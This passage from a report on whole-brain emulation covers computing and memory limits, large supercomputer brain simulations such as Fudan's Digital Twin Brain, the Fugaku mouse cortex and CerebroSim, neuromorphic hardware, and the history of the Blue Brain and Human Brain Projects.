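Some much lower figures are estimates of the brain's processing rather than of the computing needed to simulate it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the total computing power of civilisations, reports estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and uses 10¹⁶ as a rough unit. It does not claim that a computer of that speed could reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes 10¹⁵ for a human and divides by 1,000 to get 10¹² for a mouse, which is thousands of times below the survey website's figure for running a mouse brain. The two mouse figures are compatible because a program that does what a brain does might need far less computing than one that copies how the brain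 does it.

### The memory wall

The estimates so far count only arithmetic. A processor also has to fetch each number from memory and put the result back, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Computer engineers call this gap the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate it with two supercomputers.

| | Earth Simulator, Japan (2004) | El Capitan, US (2024) | Increase |
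|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 41 trillion | 1.74 million trillion | about 42,400 times |
| Memory | 10 terabytes | 5.4 petabytes | 540 times |

El Capitan has about an eightieth as much memory per unit of processing speed as the Earth Simulator had. Data transfer has also lagged behind processing. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of data transfer has grown by a factor of 1.6 to and from memory and 1.4 between chips. Over ten years, processing becomes about 240 times faster, memory 10 times faster and the links between chips 5 times faster.

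This problem is severe for brain models because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. For a mouse brain with every synapse updated every 0.1 milliseconds, nine GPUs of the kind in Colossus could do the arithmetic if each ran at its peak of about one petaFLOP/s. But each update also reads eight bytes and writes eight back, which adds up to 35 petabytes per second. Each GPU can move a little over 3 terabytes per second, so moving the data would take more than 10,000 of them. Event-driven simulation matters mainly because it reduces this traffic. At four updates per synapse per second, the traffic falls by a factor of 2,500, and a handful of GPUs could in principle carry it.

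A large model also has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. For brains with the simplest possible neurons, Schons gives 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. A GPU of this type has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them hold 1.6 terabytes and 20,000 hold 1.6 petabytes.

When a brain model is split across thousands of chips, spikes also have to travel between them. A neuron in the human cortex has about 10,000 synapses on average, so if its targets sit on many different chips, each spike requires many messages. The chips have to wait for one another, because none can safely move on until it has received the spikes that affect its own neurons, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten this wait. Some spikes take only about a millisecond to reach their targets, so a model running in real time needs about 1,000 rounds of messages per second.

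Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, write that this communication quickly comes to take more time than updating the neurons. They describe how the team behind Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain reduced that time. GPUs within a group send spikes to each other directly, while spikes for another group go through a bridge that forwards them, which greatly reduces the number of messages crossing the network at once. The GPUs also compute while data is in transit. Even so, the model ran far slower than real time.

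A brain model that runs in real time may still be too slow for some research. Wang and Aimone point out that an epileptic seizure unfolds quickly, but many other brain disorders develop over weeks or months, as do some of the changes involved in learning. Simulating a year of disease in a day requires a model that runs 365 times faster than the brain.

### Fitting the model and paying for power

All these figures are for running a finished model. Finding values for the model's parameters comes first, and it could take far more computing than a single run. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this step out because the computing it needs varies too much between projects to estimate. Shiu and colleagues fitted one number for their whole fly model, but Schons says a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which would make about 4 million billion for a human brain.

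One way to fit a model's parameters is to try many sets of values, keep those that best match the recordings, and vary them again. Suppose a mouse model needs 10,000 trials, each covering ten minutes of activity. These would take 69 days if the model runs in real time, and 19 years if it runs 100 times slower. Newer programs such as Jaxley calculate which way to adjust every parameter at once, as AI developers do when training neural networks, and this should take far fewer runs. However, the calculation normally needs a record of the model's earlier states, so it uses more memory. Faster fitting also can't make up for missing data, so parameter degeneracy would remain a problem.

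Simulating a brain also takes a lot of electricity. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A GPU of the kind above draws about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains, not counting cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1,400 an hour. A well-funded project could afford that for a single run, but fitting the model could be much more expensive if it takes thousands of runs.

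Neuromorphic computers are designed to avoid both high energy use and the memory wall. Their chips keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding the synapses of the cortex would take almost 1,300. The chips are also less suited to simulating detailed neurons, for the same reason that event-driven programs are.

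### How much detail each neuron needs

The amount of computing a human emulation needs depends most on how much of each neuron the model has to include, which researchers disagree about. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, supports including less detail. Zanichelli and colleagues cite it for the view that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how dendrites and the cell body affect each other. As its title suggests, the report is mainly about how much computing it would take to perform the brain's tasks, which is less demanding than copying a particular brain.

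*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) provides some of the best-known evidence that neurons are complicated. The researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a highly detailed model of a large neuron from the rat cortex. To do this well, a network needed five to eight layers. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic channels that pass current freely only when the voltage nearby is already raised. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

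This is good evidence that a point neuron leaves out a lot of what a cortical cell does. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's figure, because the number of layers in an artificial network doesn't measure how many compartments a biological model needs. A model with five compartments and NMDA receptors might capture most of the same behaviour. The artificial network also imitated another model, not a real cell. And because the experiment covered one cell at a time, it can't show whether the extra complexity changes what a whole circuit does, which is the question of scale separation.

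*The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) puts the computing needed at 10⁹ operations per second for a fruit fly brain and 10¹⁰ for a honeybee brain. But it says these figures leave out everything that happens inside a neuron, and that integrate-and-fire models are almost certainly too simple. Shiu and colleagues' later success with point neurons is evidence that such simple models can work, at least for the fly's feeding circuits. However, their tests mostly checked whether a neuron responded at all, so they would have missed many of the errors that a lack of detail causes.

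Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that only experiments can settle how much detail a brain model needs. Modellers could build the same mapped circuit at several levels of detail, fit each version to the same recordings, and find where more detail stops improving predictions of what happens when someone stimulates or silences a cell. The answer would greatly change the amount of computing required. If each neuron needed 800 million operations per second, as in the Fugaku model, the neurons of a human brain would need about 70 exaFLOP/s. That is seven times the website's estimate for the whole brain, and the figure would be higher if the Fugaku model ran slower than real time. Wang and Aimone suspect that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons need more computing than synapses, though they call this speculation.

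## What supercomputer runs have shown

By the estimates above, today's largest computers should be able to run a network of simple neurons as big as a human brain. Two teams in China have now done this, and a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run a smaller network in much more detail. The table compares six runs. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing needed for one second of brain activity, so a factor of 100 means the model runs 100 times slower than a real brain.

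| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Machine | Real-time factor | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer network (2013) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | Random | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,481 | Speed and memory use |
| Human-scale cerebellum (2020) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | Known anatomy | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 416 or 578 | Activity in a simulated eye-movement task |
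| Digital Twin Brain (2022) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | One person's brain scans, plus general anatomy | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | Fit to the same person's functional MRI |
| NEST GPU (2025) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point neurons | Random | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | 15, for a smaller model | Speed and memory use |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment neurons | Atlases of mouse cells and connections | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Not in the announcement | Resting activity |
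| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | Brain scans | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Unclear | Speed, memory use and sample firing patterns |

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveys the older runs and lists a factor of 416 for the cerebellum, although the figure usually quoted is 578.

The slowdown factors are only roughly comparable. A busier network takes longer to simulate because the computer has more spikes to deliver. The Digital Twin Brain needed 65 seconds per simulated second when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Lu and colleagues also built an artificial brain in which each small block of tissue connected only to two neighbouring blocks, and it ran faster than one with realistic long-range wiring. So a team can improve its speed by choosing a less brain-like network that suits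 the computer.

Better software can greatly improve performance on the same machine. In 2019, a team using about three-quarters of the K computer's nodes simulated 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, taking 322 seconds for each second of simulated activity. The network had twice as many synapses as the 2013 one and ran nearly eight times as fast. Part of the gain probably came from the wiring, which depended on the distance between neurons, so the program could assign each processor its own patch of cortex and keep many spikes local.

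### Fudan's Digital Twin Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of 86 billion neurons built at Fudan University in Shanghai. Using brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, the study's corresponding author, the team divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks, each 3 millimetres wide, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random from these probabilities. Within the cortex, it followed a layered pattern that biologists had worked out in cats.

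The model therefore roughly reproduces the main pathways of Feng's brain, but none of its synapses corresponds to a particular synapse in his head. Even the pathways involve some guesswork, because diffusion MRI doesn't show which direction a pathway carries signals, and the team assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

The published total of 47.8 trillion synapses is also hard to match with the team's other numbers. Of the model's 86 billion neurons, the 69 billion in the cerebellum receive an average of 100 inputs each, and the rest receive 1,000. That gives about 24 trillion connections, half the published total. The team may have counted each connection twice, because the model includes a fast and a slow type of receptor for both excitatory and inhibitory signals. On either count, the model has far fewer synapses than a human brain.

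The team ran the model on 14,012 GPUs and timed the last 0.8 seconds of a four-second simulation. To check the program, the researchers placed a small test network inside the large one and ran a copy of the test network on ordinary processors. The two versions produced spikes in the same milliseconds, which is good evidence that the program solves its equations consistently.

The model advances in steps of one millisecond. Over one second, these steps produced errors of about 5 per cent in the neurons' voltages compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and the errors tend to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues consider the errors acceptable because they correct the model against a new brain scan every 0.8 seconds. A day-long simulation of a person who was not being scanned would have no such correction.

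### What the fit to brain scans can show

To compare the model with a functional MRI scan, Lu and colleagues converted the firing of the neurons in each block into the blood-oxygen signal a scanner would detect. They then adjusted the synapse strengths to make the simulated signal match the real one.

A scan contains far too little information to set trillions of connection strengths individually. The team assumed that the strengths for neurons of the same type in the same block follow a shared distribution, and estimated only the parameters of those distributions. They made these estimates using a network of 200 million neurons with 100 inputs each, then used the results to choose the strengths in the full network.

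With the person at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method kept adjusting the strengths during the scan to follow the same signal that the team then used to score the model. The correlation shows how closely the researchers could make the model match that signal, but is little guide to how well it would predict a new scan. Lu and colleagues also report that larger networks produced signals highly consistent with those of the 200-million-neuron version, so the resting match gives little reason to prefer 86 billion neurons to 200 million.

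The second experiment was a fairer test. One author lay in the scanner, looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. This time the team fitted only the input to the primary visual cortex, where the correlation reached 0.98, and let the activity spread through the rest of the model, which they left at its resting settings. Across the whole brain the correlation averaged 0.53, which corresponds to about 28 per cent of the variation in the signal. It was 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex tended to match better, as one would expect if the model had the main pathways roughly right.

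This is some evidence that the model's wiring between blocks is accurate, but hardly any that its individual neurons are. A much simpler model, with one equation for the average activity of each block, could also pass a visual signal along the same pathways. The team would have to show that the detailed model matches the scans better than a simple one does.

The researchers also trained a formula to predict the person's ratings from their real scans, then applied it to the simulated scans. Its predictions correlated with the true ratings at 0.575. However, the model's input came from the person's own visual cortex during the same trials, not from the pictures, so it could already have contained information about the ratings. And because the formula produced the predicted ratings, the result doesn't show that the simulated brain can judge a picture.

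Wang and Aimone call this the first simulation of its size to use measured biological constraints and attempt a cognitive task, but they say the experiments only "paint the brain in broad strokes". Lu and colleagues write that the fit to the scans is too limited to establish the model's value for neuroscience.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced that it and several Japanese institutions had simulated a whole mouse cortex of 86 regions on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost 10,000 times fewer neurons than Fudan's, but each neuron is far more detailed, with multiple compartments and ion channels.

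Simulating neurons in this detail takes a lot of computing power. According to *CerebroSim*, the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, with about 60 neurons on each. Fudan's model had about 6 million neurons per GPU. The processors differ, but much of this gap must come from the detail of the neurons. The run reached less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's peak speed.

The Fugaku model lets researchers study questions that they can't study with point neurons. A drug that blocks one kind of ion channel has no obvious equivalent in a model without ion channels, but in the Fugaku model an experimenter could weaken that channel and see how the activity of the cortex changes.

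The answer would depend on whether the model's settings are realistic. The team took the c  ells' properties and connection patterns from the Allen Institute's Cell Types Database and Connectivity Atlas. Nobody has measured nine million mouse neurons individually, so the model has to reuse measurements from a much smaller sample. Different settings can also produce the same activity, which is called parameter degeneracy, so the model could look normal at rest and still respond wrongly to a drug.

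So far, the institute has shown the simulated cortex at rest. It presents experiments on Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and attention as possible uses. Its announcement includes neither the model's speed nor a comparison with recordings from mice. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, calls it a "technical milestone", and Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, says that it is "only the first step". Both descriptions seem right, because the run is good evidence that a large computer can handle millions of detailed neurons at once but does not show how closely the simulated cortex resembles a real one.

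### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim is the largest of these runs by number of synapses. A team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Like Fudan's model, it has 86 billion point neurons, and brain scans determine how many neurons each block contains and how likely two blocks are to connect. It has 100 trillion synapses, about twice Fudan's published total, and it includes the delays in spikes travelling between neurons, which Fudan's model leaves out. Its synapses never change, and the team writes that biologists don't yet know enough to set realistic learning rules for a whole brain.

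The team ran the full network on 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes and measured a speed of 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1 per cent of those nodes' peak speed. The main calculation scaled well. When the researchers increased both the size of the network and the number of nodes by a factor of 128, efficiency fell only to 91 per cent, or 77 per cent including setup and finishing time. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster.

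The model's speed relative to a brain is still unclear, because *CerebroSim* doesn't report how much brain activity the core computation simulated. That computation took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds at every size of machine. The model ran about 2,900 times slower than real time if this covered one second of activity, which would be slower than the K computer in 2013, but less than 50 times slower if it covered a minute, which would be faster than Fudan's model.

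The paper's figure of 1.7 billion billion operations per second on LineShine is a theoretical projection for the software's random number generator, not for the simulation. Drug screening and studies of disease are also still only plans.

The program uses a random number generator to save memory. Instead of storing the synapses, it recreates them when needed. Each neuron has a fixed starting number, or seed, from which the generator always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Each time a neuron fires, the program uses this sequence to work out which cells the neuron connects to, how strongly and with what delay, so the connections are always the same. In tests on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original.

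CerebroSim can regenerate its connections from a short formula, rather than store them, only because they are random and permanent. A real connectome has no such formula, so a program would have to store every connection. It would also have to store the strength of each synapse that learns, because that strength depends on the synapse's own history. CerebroSim's memory use is therefore a poor guide to what a faithful emulation would need, even one with the same number of neurons.

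The team also sped up communication between nodes. A typical message about a spike is only 357 bytes long, but the network works best with messages of several thousand bytes, so CerebroSim bundles messages heading the same way. It also uses the delays in the model, sending spikes that won't reach their targets for several steps while the processors do other work. These changes improved the performance of the whole program by 59 to 262 per cent compared with standard communication software.

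As a demonstration, the paper plots the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, in a normal version of the model and in one meant to represent epilepsy. The excitatory neurons' firing is more irregular and clustered in the epileptic version. The comparison covers about one neuron in 15 million and includes no recordings from patients or healthy people. The team acknowledges that the output of such models doesn't yet match functional MRI well, and hopes better models of blood flow will close the gap.

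### The JUPITER claim

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) described a faster way to build networks for a simulation program called NEST GPU. Their largest simulation had 230.4 million neurons and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Some press reports that trace back to this paper wrongly said that researchers had demonstrated a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a very large supercomputer in Germany.

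The rules at Leonardo's computing centre prevented larger runs, so the team estimated what such runs would require. They had four GPUs each build their share of a much larger network, without building the rest or simulating any activity. This works because each GPU can build its part without communicating with the others. It is a reasonable way to estimate a large network's memory needs and setup time, but it can't show how fast the network would run, since no spikes travel between GPUs.

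Golosio and colleagues concluded from these estimates and JUPITER's specifications that the machine could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is 87 times as many neurons as they had simulated. A full run may have taken place since, but the September 2026 review of large simulations in *CerebroSim* doesn't mention one.

The extrapolation seems plausible, given that others have run larger networks. The way the program handles synapses would be new. The neurons in the Leonardo simulation had 11,250 inputs each, a realistic number for the cortex, and the program stored every synapse individually. It could therefore hold measured connections in principle, although Golosio and colleagues say it still needs an efficient way to load a complete connectome from a file.

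Another test of the program used a model with more realistic wiring, which represents 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex involved in vision. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The new method cut the time to build this network from 686 seconds to 55, but barely changed the speed of the simulation, which remained about 15 times slower than real time.

### Simulating a day, a week and a childhood

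Slow simulations are impractical for anything much longer than a seizure. The table shows how long a computer would need at several speeds, counting a childhood as 18 years.

| Real-time factor | One day | One week | A childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,481 (K computer, 2013) | 6.8 years | 48 years | 45,000 years |
| 100 (within Fudan's range) | 100 days | 1.9 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 (real time) | 1 day | 1 week | 18 years |
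| 0.01 (100 times faster than life) | 14 minutes | 1.7 hours | 66 days |

At a factor of 100, a single simulated day would occupy an entire supercomputer for more than three months. Researchers who wanted to study a week of learning would wait almost two years for the first result, and they would normally need many runs with different settings. A brain that had to grow up inside the computer would be out of the question at this speed. (An emulation copied from an adult would not need a childhood, which is one attraction of copying.)

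The calculation also underestimates the time needed, because none of the human-scale models described here can learn. If Fudan's computer ran its model for two years, the synapses would not change in response to anything the simulated brain experienced. Adding learning would slow the model further.

### Neuromorphic chips and on-chip memory

The most promising way to speed up simulations is to keep memory on the same chip as the processors, as neuromorphic computers and some AI chips do. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) compare several machines on a standard test, a model of the about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses under one square millimetre of cortex.

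| Hardware | Speed compared with life | Energy per synaptic event (billionths of a joule) |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker neuromorphic computer (2019) | 1 time | 601 |
| Conventional processors (2022) | 1.9 times | 480 |
| One GPU (2023) | 3.7 times | 74 |
| neuroAIx, 35 boards of reconfigurable chips (2023) | 20 times | 48 |
| Four Graphcore AI chips (2026) | 22.7 times | 13 |

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. The energy figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover the whole circuit board while the Graphcore figure covers only the chips.

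Schöfmann and colleagues set the record of 22.7 times real time. At that speed, simulating a week of activity takes about seven and a half hours, which makes experiments on learning feasible for a small piece of cortex. Their method is also more flexible than neuroAIx, where a new neuron model may require engineers to redesign the circuits. On the Graphcore chips, they only have to recompile the program, which takes seconds.

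Neuromorphic chips often restrict the model more than general-purpose computers do. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit how the neurons can behave and how precisely a program can set the strength of a synapse. BrainScaleS-2, which represents neurons with analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip, so the test network would need more than 2,000 chips. SpiNNaker at first ran the network 20 times slower than real time, and reached real time only after programmers reorganised the work for this particular model.

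The Graphcore result can't simply be scaled up to a whole brain. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6 times. The network already fitted on four chips, and spreading it over more added communication. Holding the 164 trillion synapses of the human cortex would take about 2.2 million such chips, and spikes would have to travel much further between them.

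Energy would also be a problem. The neurons in the test fire about three times a second. At that rate, with each synaptic event using 13 billionths of a joule, running the synapses of a human cortex in real time would take about 7 megawatts, not counting the energy needed to send spikes over long distances. On-chip memory has made simulations of small circuits fast enough for long experiments, but no one has yet made a comparable measurement for a network of billions of neurons.

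### What size alone proves

Thomas Nowotny, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, distinguishes brain-sized simulations from simulations of the brain. The distinction is useful because a network with 86 billion neurons can still be wired at random. Nowotny does not oppose large models, and he and a colleague developed an earlier version of the method CerebroSim uses to recreate its synapses.

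In 2012, IBM researchers simulated a network of brain-like size, with 65 billion simple neurons and 16 trillion synapses, running 388 times slower than real time. The run showed that a computer could store such a network and deliver its spikes, but it did not bring a human emulation close, which suggests that the number of neurons is not the main obstacle. Later runs have shown the same for more synapses and more realistic pathways, at higher speeds. Computers are now large enough to run a human-sized network of point neurons.

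Some evidence suggests that size also makes a model more realistic. In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (2024), Lu, Zeng and colleagues ran versions of the Fudan model with between 50 million and 20 billion neurons, leaving out the cerebellum and brainstem. They fitted only the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and compared the rest of the model with scans. The match improved as they added neurons, and the largest version had an average correlation of 0.624 with the person's resting scan. That is more impressive than the earlier 0.93, because the team had not fitted most of the brain to the scan.

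But more neurons could improve the match for a purely statistical reason. Each block's signal is an average over its neurons, and averaging over more neurons reduces random noise. The smallest version had about 3,000 neurons per block and the largest about 1.2 million. If the neurons varied independently, that increase would reduce the noise about twentyfold. A model with a single equation for each block would have none of this noise, so the result doesn't show that a realistic model needs billions of neurons.

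The wiring experiments in the same study are more informative. When the team gradually replaced the pathways from the scans with connections between neighbouring blocks, the match got worse, although the number of neurons stayed the same. They also cut the model's connections from the primary visual cortex to later visual areas. During a task, this clearly reduced the match in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but hardly changed it across the brain as a whole. Researchers can't cut these connections in a healthy volunteer to check whether the model's activity changes in the right way, but they could compare the altered model with scans of people in whom a stroke has damaged the same pathways.

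## What the large simulation programmes achieved

Two European programmes tried to make brain simulations realistic as well as large. The Blue Brain Project ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024, and the European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded Blue Brain and was the driving force behind the Human Brain Project. Neither project produced the simulated human brain he had promised.

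### Blue Brain's method

Markram thought that neuroscientists were publishing tens of thousands of studies a year without getting much closer to understanding the brain or treating its disorders. He wanted to combine their measurements in a single model. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024) reports that he told the Swiss authorities modellers could start before anyone knew all the brain's wiring. IBM supplied a supercomputer. The first goal was to model a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about a millimetre across with tens of thousands of cells. The Swiss government funded the project, which employed more than 350 people over its lifetime, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*.

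In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said he could simulate a whole human brain within ten years, as Stefan Theil recounts in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Scientific American, 2015). Six years after the talk, the project published its first major result, a model of less than a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

### The 2015 microcircuit

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of part of the cortex that handles touch in two-week-old rats. The model has about 31,000 multi-compartment neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured only a small part of this circuitry and used rules to fill in the rest.

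| Part of the model | What the team had | How they filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron shapes | 1,009 neurons traced in three dimensions | Made copies with slightly different branches |
| Electrical behaviour | Recordings from more than 3,900 neurons | Fitted ion channels to one cell and reused the values in similar cells |
| Wiring | Detailed data on a few types of connection | Found where branches came close together, then deleted most of these contacts |
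| Synapse strengths | Measurements for a small minority of 1,941 connection types | Used averages for broad classes of connection |

To work out the wiring, a program placed the neurons in a virtual block of tissue and found every point where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. It found about 638 million points, which was far too many, so it deleted some at random. It then removed connections with very few contact points, because connected neurons in real cortex usually share several synapses. Finally, it removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. About 6 per cent of the original contacts remained.

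The synapse strengths involved more guesswork. The team grouped connections into classes, such as those from excitatory to inhibitory cells, and used the class average wherever they had no measurement. They checked the results against ten types of connection they had not used to set the strengths. The correlation between simulated and measured responses was 0.6, so the averages accounted for only about a third of the variation.

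### What the microcircuit reproduced

The model's best result was a prediction of how calcium affects the firing of neurons. Experimenters usually keep slices of brain in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level, the model's neurons fired together in slow bursts about once a second, as they do in real slices. When Markram and colleagues lowered the calcium in the model, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change. A possible cause, based on the model, is that lower calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones.

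The team also compared the model with published experiments on living animals. When they simulated deflecting a whisker, inhibitory cells tended to respond first, as in real rats, but too few cells reduced their firing. The model also reproduced a finding that some neurons fire in step with the rest of the network while others fire independently, though somewhat too many of its neurons fired in step.

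Markram and colleagues write that they did this without tuning the model, which slightly overstates the case. They did not adjust it to fit each experiment, but they ran these comparisons near the calcium level at which the network switches between synchronised and irregular firing, about 1.25 millimoles per litre. They chose that level because the effects appeared only there. They cite measurements of 0.9 to 1.1 in living brains, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. When they set the model to 1.0, one of the effects, a repeating pattern in the firing of groups of three neurons, disappeared.

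The block of tissue was also largely cut off from the rest of the brain. The team estimated that about 80 per cent of the synapses on its neurons would come from cells outside it. The simulation included some input from the thalamus, but the team mostly made up for the missing signals by applying a steady current to each cell. The simulation left out gap junctions, neuromodulation and plasticity, so it could not learn.

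Critics doubted that the model explained much. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist who built a brain model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons, commented in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* that the microcircuit captured little about biological function relative to its complexity. His criticism seems fair, although experiments did confirm the model's calcium prediction. The model reproduced patterns of activity in the cortex but did not show what the cortex uses them for. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) was more favourable. It praised a "Herculean effort to simulate a tiny part of a tiny brain" but left open how much the model would contribute.

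Later work found a weakness in the method of inferring wiring from the shapes and positions of cells. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (2026) describes a model of the same kind of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The method correctly predicted which cells one major class of inhibitory neuron connects to, but failed for two other classes without extra rules. Cell types that mostly belong to those two classes make up about half of the inhibitory neurons in the 2015 model.

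Scaling the 2015 model up to a human brain would also have required enormous computing power. Markram said that the simulation did a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, presumably of simulated time, and that a human brain would need a billion times as many. That is 4 × 10²² calculations per simulated second, which would take El Capitan more than six hours at its measured speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A human brain has fewer than three million times as many neurons as the model, so Markram's estimate must allow for much more than the extra neurons.

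### How Blue Brain ended

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. By then it defined the mission as developing the methods needed to build a brain model, mainly of a mouse. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists software for reading the scientific literature, generating realistic neuron shapes, predicting connections and running the results on supercomputers. The mouse model is detailed for most of the brain and simpler in less studied areas. It represents an average mouse, so it does not emulate any particular animal's brain.

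The project reports modelling 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron count matches that of a whole mouse brain, but the synapse count is less than half the 220 billion expected from the synapse density in mapped mouse cortex. These totals don't show how accurately the model behaves.

EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) introduced the Blue Brain Open Platform, which the project intended as its legacy. The platform combines an atlas of the mouse brain with tools that let researchers build a model of a piece of brain tissue, add their own data and simulate experiments on it. It could be useful even to scientists who doubt that anyone should simulate a whole brain yet.

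### The Human Brain Project

In 2009, the European Commission began planning a competition for "flagship" research projects that would each receive at least €1 billion. The competition was partly industrial policy, because officials feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Markram proposed a simulation that would integrate everything known about the human brain, from ion channels to conscious decisions. His colleagues were sceptical from the start. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that one neuroscientist called the plan "crap" at a meeting in Bern in January 2012.

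The Commission chose the project anyway in January 2013, along with one on the carbon material graphene. A secret jury of 25 experts made the selection, and Theil could establish only that at least one was a neuroscientist. The project's backers promised simulated drug trials, insights into Alzheimer's disease, faster computers and smarter robots. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Theil that applicants for so much money had a strong incentive to keep promising more, and that even the scientists began to repeat the promises.

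The opposition became public in July 2014, when Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget wrote an open letter criticising the project's science and organisation. About 800 scientists signed it and threatened a boycott. The project had recently added to the anger by removing cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from its core programme.

A mediation committee of 27 scientists then reviewed both sides' arguments. In March 2015 all but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. They reported that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that board members' own projects benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The committee blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

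There is reason for some caution about these accounts. At least one committee member, Peter Dayan, was a prominent opponent of the project, and Theil's article lacks Markram's side because his managers had told him not to speak to the press. But the Commission's own review also required changes to how the project was run.

### The change of aims and what survives

Markram lost his place in the project's leadership. The new management restored cognitive neuroscience, set up independent oversight and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for funding every two years. The project also moved away from simulation as its central goal and towards software and shared data, two parts of the project that even critics such as Dayan and Mainen supported.

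The project finished in 2023, having received €607 million, well short of the headline figure of €1 billion. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* credits it with more than 3,000 papers and 160 digital tools from 155 institutions. These totals can't show how much of the research the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants. The project also paid for work on the ethics of brain research.

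The Human Brain Project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online infrastructure that gives neuroscientists shared data and software. Research Professional News' *EU’s €1 billion neuroscience initiative eyes future with leadership shift* reports that the project spun EBRAINS out in 2019 as a Belgian non-profit, which later took over coordination of the whole project from EPFL. Infrastructure for many kinds of brain research is a much more modest result than a working simulation of the human brain, but it doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to build such a simulation.

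### Whether simulation brings understanding

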